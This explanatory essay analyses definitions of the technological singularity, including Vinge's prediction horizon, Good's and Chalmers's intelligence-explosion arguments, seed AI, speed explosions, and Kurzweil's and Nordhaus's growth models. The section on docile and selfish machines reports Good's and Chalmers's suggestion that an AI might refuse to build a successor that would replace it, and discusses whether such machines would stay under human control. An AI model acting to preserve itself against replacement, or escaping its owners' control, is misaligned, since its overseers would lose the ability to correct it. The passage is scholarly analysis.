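In chess, a rating lead of 200 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 76%, close to the 75% that *Skill and Prediction and Cheating at Chess* gives for the older formula. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and one of 800 gives 99%. As the gap widens, the weaker player can predict the result more accurately, even though the opponent's moves become harder to guess.

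This is possible because the forecast relies on the player's goal and skill. *Belief in Intelligence* compares the situation to one in which a friend drives you to the airport in an unfamiliar city. You cannot predict any of the turns, but you can confidently predict the destination because you know the friend wants to get there and drives competently. Someone who knew what a superhuman mind wanted could reason about it in the same way.

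The rules of chess define a player's goal. Outside chess, people might not know a superhuman mind's goals, or might know them too vaguely to picture the result. Even a correct forecast that it will achieve its goals could leave out most of what people care about. "Kasparov wins" is consistent with a vast number of final positions, so someone who correctly predicts it still can't tell where the white bishop will end up.

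Chess also restricts the available means. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, the novice does know that the program won't knock the board over. Outside chess, a superhuman mind might exploit facts that people had not discovered, so nobody could reliably list what it would not do.

Physics limits what any mind can predict. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks, where each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5^12, or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom grows to a couple of centimetres, roughly the size of the disks. No mind, however clever, could predict the ball's path much further. Vinge accepted that such limits exist, and did not expect superhumans to compute effectively with infinite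 numbers, for instance. But these limits only rule some things out, and they leave many possibilities open.

Hal Finney offered a more hopeful argument in the 1998 debate, suggesting that humans might predict some simple aspects of superhuman behaviour while missing nearly everything else. He drew on the common claim that humans would understand superhumans no better than insects understand humans, and pointed out that insects do rather well. Butterflies avoid large animals, which sometimes saves them from people with nets, and lice and cockroaches have thrived among humans. Their instincts amount to a crude model of human behaviour that is accurate about the few things that matter to them. However, insects acquired those instincts over a very long time, and the instincts did not prepare cockroaches for new dangers such as insecticide, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

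None of this refutes the milder claim. But "less understandable" has to mean less understandable to somebody.

### Whose horizon

In the 1998 debate, Michael Lorrey compared the singularity to a horizon at sea, which depends on where the observer is and recedes as the ship approaches. He argued that technology may advance faster and faster, but people's intelligence will rise with it, and so will their ability to imagine what comes next. Nobody would therefore ever reach the singularity. He added that some people at the time would find internet culture incomprehensible, so for them it was already past the horizon.

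Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. In 2010 he said many enthusiasts found this comforting because people who were themselves getting smarter might find the singularity as easy to navigate as past technological revolutions. Kurzweil similarly claims that enhanced people will keep up.

Close computer interfaces and biological enhancement both make people smarter. If the singularity came by either route, the people who were enhanced might never stop understanding events, while their unenhanced neighbours would. Under Vinge's definition, the event would then be a singularity only for the unenhanced.

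Vinge still preferred "singularity" to "horizon". He argued that a receding horizon requires an observer who remains the same individual, and that there might be no such observer after changes this large. A four-cell embryo grows into a child who in some sense includes the embryo, but it would be strange to describe this as the embryo's horizon receding.

Vinge also thought that the human mind had been flexible enough to cope with earlier technological horizons, but that this change would be about as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. This is his best answer to the objection that every age has had its own horizon. A farmer in 1400 could not have predicted radio, but somebody could have taught him to use one in an afternoon. Vinge's horizon is different because nobody could teach the people before it what lies beyond it. That difference exists only if there is strong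 superhumanity and Hanson is wrong about what a human-level mind can grasp.

Vinge still cited science-fiction writers' trouble with the future as evidence that people were already running into such a limit. By 1993 he thought the "opaque wall" had moved closer, so that even interplanetary civilisations lay behind it, where once only galactic empires might have. However, writers' difficulty in imagining the future is weak evidence about what will happen.

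### Unpredictability as a definition

Many unpredictable things are not what anyone would call a singularity, such as the aftermath of a nuclear war or the weather six weeks from now. It is also hard to tell when people lose the ability to predict, because no one can check a forecast until its date arrives. Researchers could score the ten-year forecasts made in each decade, and if those from the 2030s did far worse than those from the 1990s, that would be some evidence of such a loss. But the scores might well decline gradually, with no clear date for the loss, and a pandemic could lower them too.

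Vinge mostly avoids this difficulty because he also names a cause. In 1998 he reduced his idea to two points, that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that its existence would make progress less understandable. The arrival is an event, and the loss of understanding is its effect on people. He said the prediction horizon was "part of what I wanted to convey" by the word "singularity", along with the broader idea of a place where a simple model fails and a more complicated one has to replace it.

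Superhuman minds could arrive, explain themselves, and leave progress as easy to follow as before. That would count as the singularity if superhumanity is its essence, though Vinge would have been mistaken about what it would be like. It would not count if the singularity is the point where the old models fail. Vinge's 1993 wording allows either reading, though his remark about the essence favours the first.

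A definition of the singularity that omits its cause has little content. Dvorsky (2011), in *Hear that?*, wrote that the singularity at best describes a "social event horizon", which made it "more of a question than an answer". He looked for an answer in Good's intelligence explosion, which at least specifies a process.

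## Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

On this definition, the singularity is a runaway process in which each generation of machines designs a better one. Chalmers considers this the core sense of the word. He also describes a looser sense, in which fast technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

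An intelligence explosion is defined partly by how superintelligence arises. If human programmers wrote a superintelligent program without help from earlier machines, that would not be an intelligence explosion.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), I. J. Good wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described how engineers might build such a machine. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.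 He used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than in any science before.

The famous version comes from 1965, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
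4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Steps 1 and 2 imply that the machine is a better designer than any person, but step 3 requires a machine that can improve on itself. Chalmers argues that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than people do, then it can design a machine better than any that people could design, and therefore better than itself.

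Good's argument has a gap because he compares the machine with individuals. A company of several thousand people might spend years designing a real system. A machine that outperformed every one of them might still, working alone, produce something worse than itself. Running many copies of it could overcome this limitation.

Step 4 is weaker. Step 3 gives one better machine, perhaps only slightly better, but an explosion requires the design step to repeat many times without the gains dwindling. Good gives no argument for this in his five steps. As IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* points out, his idea was more about how the explosion begins than how far or fast it goes.

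In 1962 Good considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave computers extremely useful for retrieving information but uninspired by the standards of gifted people. Any intelligence explosion would then have to come from specially bred men and women, who might later find a way past the machines' ceiling. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling.

Good's predicted dates were wrong. He guessed 1978 in the 1962 essay, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). But his argument contains no date, so these errors count against his view of how hard the first such machine would be to build, not his view of what would follow.

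### Docile and selfish machines

People who quote Good often leave out the condition in step 5. Chalmers's quotation stops just before it, though Vinge's includes it. The condition doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, because a machine that ignored its owners could still design better machines. But the owners would then need at least one more invention, a way to control it.

Good's wording is odd because he expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it would have to be fairly docile before anyone knew how to keep it that way. He had been more direct in 1959, when he wrote that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine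 would not be humanity's tool.

An intelligence explosion would be a singularity under this definition whether humans controlled it perfectly or nobody controlled it.

Good also noticed that another kind of disobedience could prevent the explosion, since a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one that would replace it. His solution was to let the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers lists the same reluctance among his defeaters, since a machine of greater than human intelligence might realise that creating a successor was against its interests. He suspects that a lack of motivation, in people or machines, is most likely to stop an explosion. A single machine with a strong desire to build better ones might be enough to start it, but other advanced machines could obstruct it if they already existed.

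### Seed AI

Self-modification, Good's way around the problem of the selfish machine, is the main mechanism in Yudkowsky's account. In the mailing-list post *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and the architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and so on. He expected this to continue until the AI reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology, with which it could quickly build whatever else it needed. He wrote that a seed AI must be self-aware, but only in the sense of having a model of itself.

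In recursive self-improvement, a system gets better at improving itself, not just at a particular task. AlphaGo improved partly by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player, but the skill it gained was only at Go. Its learning procedure stayed as its programmers had written it, and a stronger AlphaGo was no better at designing Go programs than a weak one.

Software that works on itself does not necessarily escape this limit. An optimising compiler translates programs into fast machine code, and programmers can run it on its own source code to produce a faster compiler. The improvement stops after one round because the faster compiler still follows the same rules, so running it on the same source code produces the same compiler again.

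Suppose a program scores 100 on some scale of ability and a fixed procedure raises its score by 10 points a year. It reaches 200 after ten years and 300 after twenty. Now suppose the improvement is recursive, so that the program's ability also determines how fast it improves, and it gains 10% of its current score each year. It reaches 259 after ten years and 673 after twenty. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, draws the same contrast between a linear succession of improvements and one in which every step yields more than the last. The entry treats exponential growth as the natural result, but with weaker feedback the percentage gains would fall each year, even though the process would still be recursive.

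Recursive self-improvement is a broader category than an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to cover cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly diminish.

Chalmers notes that a seed AI well below the human level could in principle start an intelligence explosion, if it could make itself or its successors significantly more intelligent. His theoretical example is the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-improving program, which nobody had implemented when Chalmers wrote. In practice, he thought the human race was the clearest case of a system able to start an explosion.

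### Chalmers's induction

Good needed an argument that the design step would repeat, and Chalmers supplied one. His notation is simple. AI₁ is the first system of greater than human intelligence (the first AI+), and AI₀ is whoever or whatever created it. The difference in intelligence between them is δ, and a system counts as "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument then runs:

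1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n above 0, if AIₙ exists, then AIₙ₊₁ will exist, absent defeaters.
3. If AIₙ exists for every n, there will be superintelligence (AI++).
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI+, there will be AI++.

This argument uses mathematical induction. Premise 1 establishes the first case and is true by definition. Premise 2 guarantees that if one case holds, the next does too.

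Premise 2 is the only substantive premise. It relies on the claim that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could. Since AI₀ created AI₁, and AI₁ is δ ahead of AI₀, AI₁ can create a system at least δ ahead of itself. The same reasoning then applies to the new system. Chalmers calls the underlying assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

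An opponent could accept premise 2 but reject premise 3, arguing that steps of size δ might never add up to superintelligence, however many there are. Chalmers replies by treating δ as a ratio and setting superintelligence at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times. The number of generations needed is then log(100)/log(δ), rounded up. Gains of 10% per generation (δ = 1.1) reach that level in 49 generations, gains of 50% in 12, and doublings in 7.

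This also makes the argument less ambitious, and so easier to defend. The proportionality thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and for a few dozen generations, rather than for all possible minds or indefinitely.

However, the induction doesn't specify how long each generation takes to design the next. Forty-nine generations would take less than a year at a week each, but nearly fifteen centuries at thirty years each, which would be too slow to call an explosion. To justify "soon after" in his conclusion, Chalmers adds a separate premise that these systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

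### Gains that shrink

The proportionality thesis could fail because there might be an upper limit on intelligence, or because intelligence might have little to do with skill at design. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious possibility. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence allows only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

To find the total, multiply the gains together:

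1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.214

Even after infinitely many generations, the machines would be only about 21% more intelligent than the system that started the process, and they would already be 20.6% more intelligent after five. Each machine is more intelligent than its maker, as Good's step 3 requires, but there is no explosion. In Chalmers's terms, premise 2 fails because the gains fall below δ.

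Gains can also shrink more slowly than by halving each time. If the nth gain is 10% divided by n, the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, which shrink slowly enough that intelligence eventually passes every finite level. The table gives intelligence as a multiple of its starting value.

| Generations | 10% every time | 10% divided by n | Halving from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
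| 5 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 1.45 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.55 | 1.21 |

The values in the middle column grow without limit, but they would take about 60 billion billion generations to reach 100. An argument for superintelligence therefore has to show that the gains stay large enough to reach it in a feasible number of generations, not just that machines could keep improving forever.

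Chalmers has three replies to the objection that returns would diminish. He expects a 10% gain in the relevant abilities to produce all sorts of breakthroughs, which would make the next gain well over 10%. He also notes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Even if returns do diminish, he argues, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

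The Turing example shows that a small difference between designers can make a large difference to what they design, but not that the design will be more intelligent than the designer. Turing's computers weren't more intelligent than he was. He also relied on much earlier work in mathematics and engineering, so the comparison gives him credit for what other people did. The reply about speed is stronger, though it partly replaces an explosion in intelligence with an explosion in speed.

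Improvement by small steps could also get stuck at a design that no small change would improve, even though better designs exist. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because there are so many ways to vary a mind, and because a designer can spot a promising design that is quite different from the current one and move straight to it.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the hypothesis depends on growth assumptions that lack adequate support, even after the defences by Chalmers and Bostrom. This criticism seems right about the proportionality thesis as it stood in 2010. Chalmers made the thesis plausible for an intuitive measure of intelligence, but he had no data on how much a small gain in intelligence improves design ability. More recent estimates of the returns to AI research address that question more directly.

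### The choice of scale

These percentages require a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something, and whether the argument works can depend on the scale chosen. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

Suppose, for example, that the first version of a chess program has an Elo rating of 2,000 and each later version is rated 200 points above the one before. Every new version then has the same expected score of 76% against its predecessor. The next table describes five such versions on three scales. The first is the Elo rating. The second converts ratings into odds, so a program with a strength of 10 is expected to score ten points against the first version for every point it loses. The third is the expected score against the first version.

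| Version | Elo rating | Strength as odds | Score against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2,200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 3 | 2,400 | 10 | 91% |
| 4 | 2,600 | 32 | 97% |
| 5 | 2,800 | 100 | 99% |

Strength measured in odds more than triples with each new version and is up a hundredfold after four new versions. The rating rises by 10%, 9.1%, 8.3% and then 7.7%, which looks like diminishing returns. The score against version 1 can never pass 100%, so on that scale progress has nearly stopped. The same programs therefore satisfy the proportionality thesis on the odds scale but not on the other two.

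Chalmers deals with this by allowing only measures that fit reasonably well with intuitive judgements of intelligence. This excludes a scale like the score against version 1, on which a strong program and an unbeatable one get almost the same mark. The conclusion then has its ordinary meaning, that there will be machines far more intelligent than people.

Intuitions about intelligence come from dealing with people, and perhaps animals, and they quickly become unreliable above the human range. Most people would agree that Einstein was more intelligent than his average colleague. Few could say whether he was 10% more intelligent or twice as intelligent, and fewer still could make that comparison between two machines that were both more intelligent than him. One response is to talk about particular abilities, such as programming, as Chalmers does in a second version of the argument. This reduces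 the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because each ability still needs a scale.

### The speed explosion

Good described machines that become more intelligent, but machines could also undergo a runaway increase in speed alone. Chalmers credits the argument for this to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The article lists milestones for AI with estimated dates, and places self-improving AI five to ten years after a general theory of problem solving.

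The shortest statement is in Yudkowsky's *Staring Into the Singularity* (1996). Computing speed had been doubling about every two years, through the work of human engineers. Suppose that AIs with human ability take over that work, and that each doubling still needs two years of thinking. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run on chips that are twice as fast, so they do their next two years of thinking in one calendar year, and the two years after that in six months. The total is

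2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

and infinitely many doublings fit into those four years. This is a stepwise version of the growth equation with an exponent of 2. For most of the period the numbers are unremarkable, since three years in, the AIs have only reached four times their original speed. They are 1,024 times as fast about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and a million times as fast two minutes before it.

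The argument assumes that designing chips requires only thinking. Suppose each doubling also requires six months to build and test the new chips, and faster thinking can't shorten this. The doublings then take 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 9 months and so on, but never less than six months. Speed still grows exponentially, but it no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. Any fixed delay, however short, has this effect. With the six-month delay, ten doublings take nine years instead of four, which is still a thousandfold increase within a decade.

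Yudkowsky later argued, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, that giving faster chips to human chip designers would change very little, because computing speed isn't what limits their research. He expected the chipmaker Intel's usual eighteen months per doubling to become something like seventeen months or nineteen. In a speed explosion the engineers themselves run on the chips, so faster chips affect them much more directly. The example still shows that speeding up an input helps only if that input was the bottleneck. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky has since marked the 1996 essay obsolete, along with its forecast of a singularity by 2021, and no longer endorses the argument from hardware trends.

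Chalmers points out that the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are logically independent, and combining his own numbers shows this. Suppose that every two years of thinking produces a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Speed and intelligence then both pass every finite level within four years, a process that Chalmers thinks would deserve the name "singularity". If the gains in intelligence halve each time instead, speed still goes to infinity in four years, but the machines end up only 21% more intelligent. If the machines gain 10% in intelligence every year but never run any faster, they pass 100 times their starting intelligence in the forty-ninth year.

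A speed explosion alone would produce only what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, as opposed to strong superhumanity. Chalmers also mentions a third possibility that Solomonoff discussed, a population explosion, in which the number of artificial researchers rises rapidly, though they need not become faster or smarter.

Physics rules out the infinities. Chalmers notes that relativity and quantum mechanics both set limits, and that finite energy would do so even in a classical universe. Light takes half a nanosecond to cross 15 cm, roughly the width of a brain, so a machine of that size could send a signal from one side to the other at most two billion times a second, about ten million times the rate of a neuron firing 200 times a second. Reaching that limit from the neuron's rate takes 23 or 24 doublings, and on Yudkowsky's schedule the machine would get there within about the last fifteen seconds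 of the four years. A smaller machine would have a higher limit. Software faces other constraints too. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) analyses how limits on computation restrict self-improving programs.

These limits prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but as Chalmers says, human thought is unlikely to be near the physical maximum for speed or intelligence. A ten-millionfold increase would be enough to meet the definition.

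### What insiders and outsiders would observe

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter asked what an intelligence explosion would look like from inside and from outside. He imagined a society of minds living in a virtual world on computers that keep getting faster.

Outsiders, the ordinary people watching from the physical world, would see factories turning matter into better and better computers. For a while they could record the virtual society's activity and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they could measure only crude physical quantities, such as the computers' heat output. Hutter also drew on information theory, in which a fully compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it. He doubted that outsiders would still recognise what they were watching as intelligence.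 It might look to them like an unusual physical process.

Insiders, by contrast, would notice no change in their own world if their minds and virtual surroundings sped up by the same factor. A cup of virtual coffee would take as long to cool as before. They could detect the explosion only by observing the outside world, which would seem to slow down. At a thousand times normal speed, a conversation that lasted an hour for an outsider would last about six weeks for an insider. In the idealised four-year series, insiders live through two subjective years for every doubling and there are infinitely many doublings, so they would never experience the end of the fourth year.

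A pure speed explosion is dramatic for outsiders, who cannot follow it, but insiders could follow it and would hardly notice the change. Insiders could test for a rise in intelligence, however, by keeping a list of problems that earlier minds had failed to solve with as much time as they wanted, and checking whether later minds could solve them.

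## Accelerating technological change

Ray Kurzweil's best-known definition of the singularity appears in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He defines it as a future period in which the pace of technological change is "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". This definition requires neither a particular machine nor a loop in which machines design machines.

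Kurzweil's definition is robust because it names a period rather than an event. Even if general AI arrived gradually and an intelligence explosion stalled, there would still be a singularity if many technologies together changed life fast enough. The drawback is that such a period can begin unnoticed. In a dialogue at the end of the chapter, a woman asks how she will know when the singularity is upon her, and Kurzweil jokes that she will have a million emails in her inbox.

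Kurzweil also says that growth rates will stay finite, but he thinks they will be so steep that the change will look like a rupture in history to people who have not enhanced their minds. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he argued in 2003 that growth towards a true mathematical singularity was unlikely because it is hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

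### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects such a period because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which combines two feedback loops (Kurzweil, 2001). In the first, people use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next, as when engineers design new chips on existing computers. In the second, a technology that becomes cheaper and more useful attracts more money for improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.

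Any single method used in a technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off. Kurzweil argues that when one method levels off, a new one takes over, so the technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially even though none of its methods does.

His mathematical model covers both loops. Let V be the computing speed that a dollar buys and W the knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, at a rate g, and knowledge grows in proportion to spending times V, then

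W = W₀ · exp[(c/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

where W₀ is the starting level of knowledge and c is its initial growth rate. This is double exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. The solution in Kurzweil's essay contains a slip, because its exponent grows only as the square of time, but the curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

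Across 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

This is good evidence in the case of computing. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. He thought that the speed of individual chips might have been growing more slowly since the early 2000s, but that parallel and cloud computing had made up for this in many applications. That is roughly what Kurzweil's account of successive methods predicts. Still, four past changes of method do not guarantee that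 a replacement will always be ready in time.

### What a year of progress measures

The step from computing to technology in general is much weaker. Kurzweil holds that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring "on the order of" 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. If the rate starts at one year of progress per calendar year and doubles smoothly every ten years, the total for the century is

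∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2)(2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800

Kurzweil seems to have applied the rate reached at the end of each decade to the entire decade, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress for this century. The same method gives his figure of 20 years for the twentieth century, where the integral gives 14.4. The method overstates progress in both centuries by the same proportion, so his claim that this century will see roughly a thousand times as much progress as the last does follow from his assumption.

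The larger problem is that the total depends on how one measures a year of progress, defined as the amount the world made in 2000. Kurzweil's own curve for computing gives totals for the twenty-first century that are far from 14,800 years: about 196 if progress is counted in doublings of speed per dollar, and more than 10⁴⁹ if it is counted in raw calculations per dollar.

Kurzweil measures the rate of change in technology as a whole by how often fundamentally new methods or other milestones appear. He plots the time between each milestone and the next against how long ago the earlier one happened, and the points fall roughly on a straight line on logarithmic axes. He repeats this with fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan, to show that the result doesn't depend on his own choice of milestones.

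But everyone who compiles such a list knows more about the recent past and probably considers more of it important. Kurzweil's graph shows signs of this bias. He counts two billion years from the origin of life to complex cells and fourteen years from the personal computer to the World Wide Web. Each gap is about half the time between its first milestone and when he wrote. If every gap is a fixed fraction of the time left before the present, milestones get closer together without limit as they approach the present, whatever the date. A historian who chose milestones the same way in 1900 would probably have drawn a similar line that converged on 1900.

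### The knee of the curve

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that progress was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. The mathematical objection is that an exponential curve has no knee. If a quantity doubles every year, its next ten years look exactly like its last ten, only 1,024 times larger:

2^(t+10) = 1,024 × 2^t

The apparent bend comes from the scale of the graph. On a chart that runs from year 0 to year 10, with the top of the vertical axis at the final value, the curve stays in the lowest 5% of the chart until well into year 6 and then seems to take off. On a chart that runs to year 20, the apparent take-off comes ten years later, and the first ten years look flat.

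Kurzweil's curve is double exponential, so its relative growth rate rises over time. Its doubling time is about 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2045. The rise is smooth, and nothing in the formula distinguishes 2045 from 2035 or 2055.

Kurzweil illustrates the knee of an exponential curve with a lake on which lily pads double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the water, leaves for a few weeks, and returns to find the lake covered and his fish dead. The last seven doublings matter more than the earlier ones only because the lake has a fixed size. Dating a singularity in the same way requires a real-world limit that corresponds to the size of the lake.

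### How Kurzweil reaches 2045

Kurzweil uses the combined computing power of all living human brains, which he puts at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will provide at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as much as all human brains.
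3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's new machines will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains today.

Kurzweil doesn't consider the first of these milestones profound enough to be the singularity, so he chooses the second. In an interview, he described this choice with the words "I set the date".

AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason why a billionfold excess would transform society when parity would not. It also notes that he compares the computers produced in one year with all existing brains, although this probably makes little difference.

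Kurzweil's date for the singularity is sensitive to both the threshold and the growth rate. If growth were steady between his two milestones, a thousandfold increase would come in the second half of the 2030s. A billionfold increase takes thirty doublings, so reaching it between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s requires a doubling about every five months. At the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2005, thirty doublings would take until the early 2060s. He also accepts that hardware is not enough without matching software, which he expected to come from studying the brain.

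He has continued to make this argument. The NZ Herald describes him showing a reporter a graph of 85 years of growth in computing power per dollar to explain why the singularity was only twenty years away.

### Von Foerster's population formula

A true finite-time singularity does not need a chosen threshold, because the date comes out of the fit. The population curve that von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 is the clearest example:

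N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the world's population and t is the calendar year. As t approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the denominator goes to zero. The fitted date has an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way, and changing the graph's scale would not change the date.

The reasoning behind the formula resembles Kurzweil's first feedback loop. Animals in a crowded habitat compete, so their populations grow more slowly. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect itself better against nature and grow faster. The three researchers assumed that the relative growth rate rises as a power of N. From the data, they estimated that power at about 1, which makes the exponent in the growth equation about 2.

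The table compares the formula with the actual population at the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

Writers date the formula's failure differently because some look at the growth rate and others at total population. Growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s and fell below the formula's rate during the 1970s. The total had started above the curve, however, and according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) it fell behind only around 1993. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby could still publish "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, more than a decade after the mechanism had begun to fail.

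The trend broke because one link in the loop reversed. As Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, population had grown quickly because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because people were having more of them. Once most children survived, parents chose to have fewer, and contraception and the move to cities helped them do so. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Technology kept improving, but it no longer produced more people. Kurzweil's loops could break in a similar way if better computers stopped leading to faster progress elsewhere.

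### Tests for an economic singularity

Economists have tested for that link directly. Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as the point at which growth passes 20% a year, enough to double the economy in under four years. He pointed out that cheap computing doesn't necessarily lead to such growth, because it can't replace goods such as food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials.

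The effect of faster computers on economic growth depends on how easily information can replace other goods. In a hypothetical economy that produces only information and handicrafts, progress is rapid in the first and almost absent in the second. If people readily switch to information as it gets cheaper, it comes to dominate their spending, and the whole economy grows nearly as fast as the information sector. If they still want handicrafts, they spend a growing share of their income on them, and overall growth falls towards the handicraft rate, however fast computers improve.

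The same reasoning applies to production, where the question is whether machines can replace workers. *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation by Nordhaus in which technology makes capital 10% more productive every year and capital replaces labour fairly easily. Economic growth accelerates in this simulation even though the rate of innovation stays constant, so explosive growth is possible without the ever faster technological change that Kurzweil's definition requires.

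Nordhaus worked out six signs that an economy like this would show as it approached a singularity, then looked for them in US data.

| Expected sign | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, on a slight downward trend | Negative |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
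| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% to 6.4% between 1960 and 2012 | Positive |
| Wages grow faster | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

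A seventh test looked at whether consumers were shifting their spending towards fast-improving industries, and it was also negative. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. Nordhaus extended the trend since 2000 and found that the share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take twenty years. The trend in information capital gave a date more than a century away. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

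The result is less firm than the count of five negative tests to two positive ones suggests. Nordhaus considered the two positive tests the least affected by errors in measuring prices, and perhaps the most useful. Such errors are a concern because national accounts record a free map or torch on a phone as worth nothing. A straight line fitted to data that end in 2014 also cannot show a later change of direction. However, Nordhaus did not think that mismeasurement was large enough to hide an acceleration, and rapid progress in computing had by then continued for more than half a century without producing one.

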